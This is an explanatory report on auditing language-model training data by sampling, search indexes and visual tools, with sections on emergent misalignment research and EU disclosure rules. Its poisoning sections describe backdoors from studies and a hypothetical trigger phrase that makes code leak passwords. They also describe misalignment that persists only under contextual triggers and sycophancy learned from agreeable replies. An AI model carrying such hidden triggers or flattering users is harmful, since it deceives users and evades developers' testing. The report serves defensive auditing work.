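# Visual tools for auditing language model training data: what people can find and where automated filters must take over

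## What the auditor has to read, and what can be wrong with it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from collections of text, and in the process picks up grammar and facts, as well as which requests to refuse and which opinions to endorse. Auditing training data means examining those collections for material that would teach a model something its developer or the public does not want. Developers audit before training to decide what to remove, and afterwards to explain why a model behaves as it does. Outside researchers do the same when they can get the data.

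Nobody can read all of a large training dataset, so auditors depend on software. Automated filters delete or flag text without a person reading it. Visual and interactive tools (search engines, maps, charts, ranked lists) show a person a small number of texts to judge. How far an auditor can rely on either depends on what the dataset contains and what is wrong with it.

### The stages of training

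OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one of the few models whose training data has all been published. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that matches a model's answers to its training texts, reports how much data each training stage used for the instruction-following version.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
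| Pretraining | Mostly web pages | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mix | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference data, problems with checkable answers | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token likelier. Most of the people who wrote the pages in a pretraining corpus were not writing for a machine, and the model learns their attitudes along with their vocabulary. Mid-training repeats this process on material that developers have chosen for quality or for particular skills. The figure of 81 million excludes sources already in the pretraining count.

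Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, using what auditors call fine-tuning data. Developers start with example prompts paired with replies worth imitating, then move on to preference data. Each preference pair contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person or another model judged better. The label doesn't include the reason for the judgment, so the model learns from whatever tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

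Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model to score the answers. For each pair it minimises −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where *a* is the logarithm of the ratio between the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and *b* is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label teaches the model to favour the worse answer.

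Only about one in 1,900 OLMo training documents is from post-training, but these documents are used to train the model to answer people, so an auditor with limited time has good reason to start with them.

### Four kinds of fault

Openly harmful text is the easiest fault to recognise. Any competent reader would recognise a forum post that calls a town's Roma families vermin and urges the neighbours to burn them out, but finding that post among three billion documents is hard. Context still matters, because a historian may quote the post to condemn it, and a filter that works on words alone will delete the historian's text along with the original.

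Wrong labels are harder to see. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol a toddler may have. One answer confidently gives an adult dose, the other tells the parent to go by the child's weight and the leaflet in the packet, and an annotator marks the first as better. A collection may deliberately include bad medical answers as the rejected answers in such pairs, so to catch the mistake a reader has to see the label next to both texts and know enough to disagree with it.

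Poisoned data comes from someone who wants the model to misbehave. An attacker might post 300 programming tutorials that are sound except that, wherever a comment mentions a "Tamsin build", the code also sends the user's password to an outside server. A model trained on them may acquire a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the phrase "Tamsin build". Developers who test the model without that phrase will see it behave normally. The auditor has a similar problem, because they don't know which phrase to search for.

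Some harmful patterns can't be seen in any single example. For example, a dataset might contain ten thousand courteous customer-service replies that all concede the customer's point. A reviewer would pass any one of them, but together they teach a model to agree with whoever is talking to it, including a user who has decided to stop taking insulin. A reviewer can find this fault only by counting how often the replies disagree with the customer. Even counting may fail in cases of subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to that trait.

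### How narrow data can change a model's values

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that an auditor who cares about values can't skip the technical material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as cases in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples from one domain and the model then misbehaves in unrelated contexts. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they trained on insecure code behaved badly well beyond coding. A reviewer who opened one of the insecure programs would probably have classified it as a coding fault. Studies of this kind ask the model a small set of unrelated questions after the narrow training, have a judge score the answers, and count those past a threshold as misaligned.

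The later paper *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found *emergent misalignment* consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models it covers. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Severity correlated with model size (0.67), so the absence of misalignment in smaller models is weak evidence that larger ones will avoid it. Models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. For fine-tuning services that give customers no intermediate copies of the model, the alternative is a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

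*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews two findings that affect where an auditor should look. Tice and colleagues (2026) compared four pretraining data conditions, and models from all four, including the one with the least initial misalignment, showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Cleaning the pretraining corpus evidently does not protect a model from a bad fine-tuning set. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) examined three mitigations in production use and found that they lowered the rate of misalignment but also made some of it appear only in response to contextual triggers, including entirely benign prompts. A developer who checks the repaired model with the usual questions could miss the misalignment that remains.

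Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of misbehaviour depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold, and that the usual evaluations can count a loss of ability as a change of values. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Across 8 open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that some models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways.

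A dataset's effect also depends on the model trained on it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on individual questions before narrow training could predict its later scores on those questions. An auditor can therefore identify a suspicious dataset by reading it, but needs to experiment on a given model to predict how the dataset will affect it.

### What interactive tools add to a list of files

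A corpus arrives as a directory of files with names, sizes and perhaps a source for each. An auditor can learn from these that forty gigabytes came from discussion forums, but not what people discussed there.

Visual analytics means interactive, linked charts, maps and lists that let a person filter a dataset and read the texts behind each mark. An auditor might plot the customer-service replies by length, notice a spike at exactly 212 words, click on it and find the same template 900 times. Many of the maps use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can group texts on the same subject even when they have no words in common, or lay them out on a flat map, called a projection, that places similar texts close together.

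In exploratory search, the auditor starts without a fixed question and uses each result to choose the next query. Someone looking for material on self-harm may begin with clinical terms, find a forum whose members use a slang word for it, then search for that word and find a hundred pages that the first query missed. A fixed list of banned words would include the slang only if its author already knew it.

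Ai2, which builds such tools itself, recommends this kind of hands-on work because it gives developers "a nuanced intuition" for what is in the data and therefore in the model. Its catalogue of tools includes full-text search over the C4 and ROOTS corpora, a program that counts and compares attributes across several pretraining corpora, and an explorer that sorts popular fine-tuning sets by source, licence, language and topic. Ai2's claim about intuition is modest, and only tests can show whether people who use these tools find more bad data.

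### Who can look

All of this requires access to the training data, which few people have. Liu and colleagues note that training corpora are often proprietary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in December 2025 still ranked the composition of training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose what they trained on.

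Lawmakers have responded by requiring summaries. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary under twelve headings. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, lost in March and is appealing. The European Union's AI Act requires more detail. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of the training content, from pretraining to fine-tuning, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

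| Data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Text as a whole | Size, as one of three ranges (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, over 10 trillion); types of content; languages; date of the latest data |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of all the public data of its medium; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and in which medium |
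| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small firms, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower) |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
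| Other sources, including human-labelled sets | A description in words |

Developers must also describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or any individual work. The size ranges are so wide that OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus of two billion. Developers can cover preference data, where wrong labels do harm, in a few sentences under one of the last two headings. The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and it is a weak tool for finding bad data.

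The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists postponements for high-risk AI systems but none for the summaries.

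Many developers complied late. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Much smaller developers had published theirs, and the Swiss AI Initiative earned an A for transparency. By early August there were 39 summaries, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of those three authors work. The group complained that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls, and that most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version.

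The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lack one. The group's grades for summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. The AI Office is investigating. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

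Orr argues that even fuller disclosure would fall short, because a list of contents does not explain why a developer included one source and dropped another. Auditors face a more basic obstacle, since even a complete summary does not let them read the documents. Outsiders who want to sample, search or map real training text have to use open corpora such as C4, ROOTS or OLMo's, and hope that secret corpora have similar problems.

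## How much a person can cover by reading samples

An auditor who has the data can read some of it, which was the usual method even at Google in 2024. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten people there who built tools for language model data, trained the models or evaluated them. All ten judged data by looking over a handful of examples in a spreadsheet. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." They liked spreadsheets because they were quick to learn and easy to share, including with the directors and lawyers who had to review safety data. Seven also wrote their own analysis code. Model developers said they looked at training data only when a model's output surprised them, so a backdoor that testing didn't trigger would give them no reason to look.

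Practice may have changed since then, but *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports that people still sample because they can't inspect everything. It is based on interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. One engineer worked with laser scans of roads, where automated checks miss some misplaced lane markings and there was "no way to check every one of them" by hand. The engineer's team therefore trains a model on the annotations, runs it over all the data, and has people recheck the scans where its predictions differ most from the labels. This finds far more errors than reading could, but the model learned from the same kind of annotations and can miss the faults they share. Nine of the 16 practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems and at most three on foundation models, so the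 study is weak evidence about how language model developers work today.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose a share *p* of the documents in a dataset is bad. If *n* documents are drawn independently at random, each is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one bad document is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 2% of the documents are bad, someone who reads ten random ones has an 18% chance of seeing a bad one.

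If a fraction *p* of the documents have the problem an auditor is looking for, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* for small *p*, the auditor needs to read about 3/*p* documents.

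| Fault | Prevalence | Items to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault in one document in 50 | 2% | 150 | 2.5 hours |
| 100 bad pairs among 260,000 preference pairs | 0.04% | 7,800 | 130 hours |
| 250 poisoned documents in a corpus the size of OLMo's (3.08 billion) | 0.000008% | 37 million | About 300 working years |

The size of the dataset changes how many documents a person must read to find a fault only if it changes how common the fault is. Finding a fault that affects 2% of documents takes 150 readings in a corpus of either a hundred thousand or three billion documents, which is why sampling works so well for common faults.

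Reading 7,800 of the 260,000 preference pairs, or 3%, at a minute each takes 130 hours. That is more than three weeks of full-time reading, and a minute is not long to compare two answers and decide whether the label is right. The reader should expect to see about three of the 100 bad pairs. That may be enough to reveal that something went wrong in the labelling, but the rest are still in the training set, and finding most of them by reading alone means reading most of the data.

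The formula also counts every bad document a reader sees as found. If the reader recognises only a fraction *r* of them, the number to read rises to 3/(*rp*). A reader who spots one wrong medical label in three would need to read 23,400 pairs instead of 7,800. For the over-agreeable customer-service replies described earlier, *r* is close to zero, so reading more of them one at a time barely helps.

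If an auditor who can recognise bad documents reads *n* random documents and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the corpus is bad. After 300 clean documents, that limit is 1%, which would be 31 million documents in OLMo's pretraining corpus.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016%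 for the largest.

When Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as it had in pretraining. Before this work, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large corpora safer. Adding clean data makes the poison rarer and harder for a reader to find, without weakening it much.

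Adding clean examples to poisoned data sometimes helps the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small poisoned set that failed to teach a backdoor by itself could teach it reliably once mixed with clean examples of the same task. A reader who judges examples one by one can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole set.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a less alarming result for 250 documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command in 32 attempts at each test prompt.

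| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 600 million to 4 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 6 to 260 billion | 15 to 100 billion |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Running an attacker's command |
| Point of measurement | During and after pretraining | After clean post-training |
| Runs per setting with 250 documents | 3 | 1 |
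| Result with 250 documents | Backdoor at every size | 0% success in all five runs |

These results are compatible. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that researchers can measure in a model straight out of pretraining. Running a command is more specific, and the model has to carry it over from web text into the format of an agent's conversations. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They also cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors lasted through fine-tuning and DPO, and they regard the evidence on survival as inconclusive.

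The five runs also don't prove that post-training removes a backdoor. Hu and colleagues give no success rates for these models before post-training, so the models may never have learned the behaviour. Backdoors did survive when more of the data was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once on 1.4% of test prompts, though smaller models given the same number stayed at or near zero. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the rate at 4 billion parameters was 92.7% for the more effective of two triggers and 10.5% for the other. At that level of poisoning, the success rate rose with model size, so the zeros for small models are only weak evidence that the much larger models companies sell would be safe.

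The true number for a corpus like OLMo's is unknown. Its 4,575 billion pretraining tokens are nearly 18 times the most that Souly and colleagues used, so applying their 250 to it is an extrapolation. But an auditor who reads random samples is in trouble over a wide range of possible answers:

| Poisoned documents among 3.08 billion | Documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at one a minute |
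|---|---|---|
| 250 | 37 million | About 300 working years |
| 2,500 | 3.7 million | 31 working years |
| 50,000 | 185,000 | 18 months |
| 500,000 | 18,500 | 8 weeks |

Reading becomes a realistic way to find the poison only at hundreds of thousands of documents, and only if the reader can tell a poisoned document from a clean one.

All these counts refer to documents that reach the training set. An attacker who posts documents on the open web would lose some when crawlers skip pages or filters delete text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much malicious text gets through, and concludes that attacks using public web pages are feasible.

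### Where small samples are enough

Reading random samples works best when a large part of a dataset is bad and nobody has checked it. *Quality at a glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports human ratings of small samples from 205 single-language corpora in five well-known public datasets. At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text. In a significant fraction of the rest, fewer than half the sentences were of acceptable quality, and many corpora were labelled with the wrong language.

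Kreutzer and colleagues report that even people who were not proficient in a language could easily detect these problems. The arithmetic helps explain why so little reading was enough. If half the sentences in a corpus are bad, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one. If none of 100 random sentences is usable, the usable share of the corpus is almost certainly below 3%, and the auditor can drop the corpus or go back to whoever built it.

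Estimating how common a fault is takes more reading than noticing it. The usual margin of error is about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true share of faulty sentences and *n* is the number read. With 100 sentences and a true share of 50%, the margin is 10 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reject a corpus but too rough to rank two mediocre ones.

Checks of this size are still common. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a paper on language tutoring for African languages, native speakers checked 100 random AI-generated items per language against four criteria. The paper calls this a practical compromise between effort and confidence, and it is a sensible one for judging general quality. But more than a third of the time, a sample of 100 would miss a fault present in 1% of the items. If those items contained insults that a learner might innocently repeat, the developers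 would want a larger sample or a search aimed at insults.

Estimates for the web as a whole have relied on much bigger samples. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) studied a Common Crawl release of 2.6 billion pages from late 2020. They drew 1% of its files at random and filtered the pages by language, which left 5,835,339 pages. A person reading one page a minute would need 49 working years to read them all, so the researchers used automated detectors, which found hate speech and sexually explicit material.

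A sample that large is far larger than an auditor needs to estimate the rate of a common fault. If 5% of pages contain hate speech, a random sample of 1,000 pages puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points, and one person could read them in two or three days. The extra millions of pages help auditors find rare material and compare many kinds of site. But a larger sample doesn't make the automated detectors more accurate, so there is a good case for having people read a small random sample alongside any automated count. Luccioni and Viviano also drew their pages from files that each hold tens of thousands, and if pages in the same file tend to resemble one another, the sample carries less information than its size suggests.

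### Choosing which documents to read

The formulas hold only if every document has the same chance of selection. The first rows of a file rarely meet that condition, because files usually have an order. A program may have written the rows by source, date or length, so the first ten could all be recipes from one website. New material often goes at the end. A toolmaker told Qian and colleagues that various teams contribute subsets to a training mix and that "nobody really reviews it because you can't". An auditor who reads only the top of such a file will keep seeing the oldest subset and miss any bad ones added later. The auditor can easily avoid this by giving every row a random number, sorting by it, and reading from the top.

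Even a random sample can miss a small part of the data that is mostly junk. Suppose a corpus is 99% English and 1% Swahili, and 1% of the English pages and 60% of the Swahili pages are junk. A random sample of 100 pages will probably include one Swahili page or none. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the corpus into groups and draws a random sample from each. A sample of 100 pages from each language would include about 60 junk pages in Swahili, and the auditor would notice the problem within the first five or six Swahili pages.

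The auditor then has to multiply each language's junk rate by its share of the corpus and add the products. This gives the correct estimate, that about 1.6% of the corpus is junk, whereas pooling those 200 pages would give about 30%. The 60% rate is also worth reporting because it describes the Swahili text a model will learn from.

Language is an obvious way to divide web data. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Common Crawl is strongly skewed towards English, and its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, which makes it less likely to include domains related to digitally marginalised communities. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech, partly so that researchers can study it. An auditor who samples the corpus without dividing it by language will read mostly English and learn little about, for example, hate speech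 in Amharic.

Sampling by date can reveal a change that is hard to see in an overall sample. If a spammer took over a local news site in March, monthly samples would show ordinary reporting before then and loan adverts afterwards.

Dividing the dataset doesn't help an auditor find documents that never entered it. One of the practitioners Gopinath and colleagues interviewed worked with records of car crashes. The most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a team could study 10,000 records and still miss the crashes that account for most deaths. To spot a gap like that, an auditor needs a list from another source of what the dataset should contain.

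Sampling each source separately can make even rare poisoned documents findable, provided the attacker used few sources. If all 250 poisoned documents were in one forum of 50,000 pages, they would make up 0.5% of it, and an auditor who read 600 random pages would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute a page, an auditor who already suspected the forum could do this in ten hours. With 10,000 forums of that size and no reason to suspect any of them, the auditor would have to read 600 pages from each, or six million in total.

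## Searching a whole corpus by words and phrases

An auditor who can guess some of the words in a bad document doesn't have to hope that a random sample turns it up. If the 250 poisoned pages scattered over those 10,000 forums all advertised the same fake bank, a search for the bank's name could find them in a second or so. Search is this fast because a program has already read the whole corpus once and built an index, a record of where words or phrases occur. Two kinds of index do most of the work, and a corpus of three sentences is enough to show how they differ:

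1. vaccines cause autism
2. vaccines do not cause autism
3. measles can cause deafness

### Looking up words and ranking the results

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. It lists each distinct word and where it occurs, so the entry for "autism" points to sentence 1, word 3, and sentence 2, word 5. To find sentences that contain both "vaccines" and "autism", the program compares two short lists without reading sentence 3. The word positions also allow phrase searches. "Vaccines cause" matches only sentence 1, because that is the only sentence where "cause" comes directly after "vaccines".

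A query on a web corpus can match millions of pages, so search engines rank them, usually with a formula called BM25. For each query word that a document contains, BM25 adds

IDF × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*A*)), where IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)).

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *A* is the average document length. *N* is the number of documents and *n* the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. The constants are usually *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. As *f* grows, the fraction approaches *k* + 1, so the twentieth repetition of a word adds very little.

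For the query "vaccines cause autism", sentence 1 scores 1.20, sentence 2 scores 0.97 and sentence 3 scores 0.13. The false claim and its denial have similar scores. The words "do not" lower the score only by making the sentence longer.

### Finding exact phrases

A suffix array is better suited to long phrases. To build one, a program takes the text that begins at each word and runs on to the end of the corpus, then sorts all these strings alphabetically. The toy corpus has twelve words and so twelve strings:

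| Row | Starts at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | autism / measles can… |
| 2 | 3 | autism / vaccines do… |
| 3 | 10 | can cause deafness |
| 4 | 7 | cause autism / measles… |
| 5 | 2 | cause autism / vaccines… |
| 6 | 11 | cause deafness |
| 7 | 12 | deafness |
| 8 | 5 | do not cause… |
| 9 | 9 | measles can cause… |
| 10 | 6 | not cause autism… |
| 11 | 1 | vaccines cause autism… |
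| 12 | 4 | vaccines do not… |

The array stores only the middle column. All occurrences of a phrase are in consecutive rows, so the program needs to find only the first and last. For "cause autism" these are rows 4 and 5, which gives a count of two, and the program can use the middle column to find the phrase in the texts. It finds the first and last rows by repeatedly halving the range of rows to search, which takes about 40 halvings for each in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

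*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token. Building it for the 1.4-trillion-token RedPajama corpus took about two days on one large machine, and counting a phrase of any length then took under 20 milliseconds on average. OLMoTrace uses the same engine to match a model's answers to its training texts.

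The main drawback is the disk space required. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces it with an FM-index, a compressed structure that geneticists use to search DNA. The FM-index stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, plus a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the other entries as needed. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, and Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. The compression makes queries slower, and counting a string of 1,000 characters takes up to 25 seconds. Searches are also case-sensitive, so a search for "vaccines cause autism" misses the phrase where it starts a sentence.

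### Matching phrases with similar meanings

Exact search misses passages that use different words from the query. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each word in the vocabulary an embedding. For the query "homemade bombs", the program finds one group of words whose embeddings are close to that of "homemade" and another group for "bombs". It merges the inverted-index entries within each group, then keeps the places where a word from the first group comes directly before a word from the second. The program does the slow work of comparing embeddings only on the vocabulary, so it can search 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia in a tenth of a second.

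Exact search found "homemade bombs" 107 times in that corpus, while SoftMatcha found 1,473 matches, including "home-made grenades" and "homemade missiles". Search by embedding whole passages, which the next section covers, returned an article on surviving an atomic attack and another on a nuclear bomb. Deguchi and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,473 matches were harmful, and many encyclopedia articles that mention homemade grenades are probably about wars.

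*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 1.4 trillion tokens and to matches with a word added or missing. A ten-word query has an enormous number of possible variants, so the program builds them one word at a time and drops any that never occur in the corpus.

| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini | SoftMatcha 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount indexed | 5 trillion tokens | 46 TB of text | 1.4 trillion tokens (6.7 TB) |
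| Index size | 7 bytes per token | 0.44 times the text | 3.2 times the text |
| Query time | Under 20 ms on average to count a phrase | Up to 0.4 s to count ten characters | Under 0.28 s for 95% of soft searches |
| What it matches | Exact sequences of tokens | Exact characters, including capitals | Similar words in the same order |

Yoneda and colleagues tested soft search by looking for benchmark questions that had leaked into a training corpus, where a model could memorise them. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. Some were the same maths problem with different numbers.

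That is a modest gain over exact search, and an auditor looking for harmful opinions can't assume the same precision, because people word an opinion more freely than they copy a test question. SoftMatcha 2 also compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." to "United States". Its looser matching can also return phrases with a different meaning. For example, a search for "olympics gold medalist" also returns silver medalists, and a search that ignores small extra words may match a phrase with an added "not".

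### What searches of real corpora have found

Two earlier projects showed what auditors could learn from such indexes. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) indexed the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They built 13 BM25 indexes for different languages and one suffix array for the whole corpus. Searches found at least five passages falsely arguing that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They also found text in Danish and Ukrainian, which were not on the corpus's list of languages.

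Piktus and colleagues also used the tool to investigate a bias against Muslims. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3 often continued the words "Two Muslims walked into" with violence, and 4 of 10 continuations from BLOOM mentioned guns or death. Searching for that exact phrase turned up academic papers about the bias. Searching for just "Two Muslims" was more useful, because it showed that many of the matching passages from OSCAR, the web-crawled part of the corpus, mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and scientific papers were more varied. This gives an auditor a specific source to examine, though it doesn't prove that OSCAR caused the bias.

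*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) combined search with counting across ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. Counting can reveal problems that nobody thought to search for. For example, about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. In another corpus, The Pile, nearly 1% of the documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a set of maths problems to that length.

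*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a search of training data for a model that was still in development. The data came from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset that the Swiss project SwissAI had filtered. The researchers indexed 1.5 terabytes of the filtered data, in four languages, with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine built on inverted indexes. They searched it for insults and slurs from Weaponized Words, a published dictionary.

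| | German | French | Italian | Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 634 GB | 515 GB | 329 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Index | 400 GB | 313 GB | 196 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Time to build | 8 hours | 15 hours | 5 hours | 25 seconds |
| **Average query time** | | | | |
| Any of the words | 0.19 s | 0.19 s | 0.16 s | 0.01 s |
| Phrase | 0.09 s | 0.19 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| One exact word form | 0.18 s | 0.11 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
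| Boolean combination | 0.08 s | 0.07 s | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| Fuzzy | 3.46 s | 2.06 s | 1.18 s | 0.04 s |

The French index took longer to build than the German one, although there was less French text, because the researchers had divided the French index into too few parts. The abstract reports that all searches take under two seconds, but fuzzy queries took longer than that on average in both languages. A fuzzy query catches misspellings by accepting words that differ from the search term by a letter or two. A wait of three and a half seconds is fine for a person typing one query, but it matters more to someone running thousands of terms, who may need fuzzy queries because people often misspell slurs on purpose to get them past word filters.

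Choosing the wrong query type can also lead an auditor to conclude that a phrase is absent when it isn't. In this system, a search for one exact word form returns nothing if the auditor types two words, however common the phrase is.

### Why a hit count is not a harm count

Altemir Marinas and colleagues also indexed an English dataset, FineWeb-edu-score-2, and searched part of it for "vaccines cause autism". They print nine of the top results, of which, judging by the extracts, five reject the claim, two make it, and two are about court cases brought by parents. The first result in the ordinary word search, with a score of 25.44, was a parenting site explaining that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. A page claiming that vaccines do cause autism scored 25.31.

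Requiring the exact phrase didn't solve the problem. One of the phrase results contains the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" followed by the answer "No." The index also drops very common English words to save space, and Elasticsearch's standard list of such words includes "no" and "not". If the researchers used that list, their main index omits the words that most often reverse a claim.

The searches for insults had similar problems. "Halt die Fresse", rude German for "shut up", returned a joke encyclopedia, a page quoting a translation dictionary, and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. "Transtrenders", a term for people accused of pretending to be transgender, returned several pages objecting to the word. It also returned Transtrend, an investment firm, apparently because the software strips word endings and reduced both words to the same root.

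An auditor who deleted every match would also delete refutations and objections, such as the historian's text in the earlier example. The model might well then learn less about why using a slur is wrong.

Elasticsearch stops counting hits at 10,000 unless the user changes a setting, so the reported number can be lower than the number of matching pages. In the three large languages, queries averaged between 4,480 and 9,382 hits, depending on their type. If Altemir Marinas and colleagues didn't change the setting, the true counts for common insults could be far higher.

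Someone has to read a sample of the hits to turn them into an estimate of harm. Elazar and colleagues searched for personal information using patterns of digits and characters, then checked 100 random matches by hand for each kind of information in each corpus. In one corpus of scientific papers, all 100 phone number matches were real phone numbers, but only 7 were in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions.

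The same check works for opinions. Suppose a phrase has 9,000 hits, and 20 out of 100 randomly chosen ones make the harmful claim. The estimate is then 1,800 harmful pages, give or take about 700. The sample has to be random because the top-ranked results are the pages where the query words are most concentrated. For "halt die Fresse", several of the top results were junk pages that repeated the phrase.

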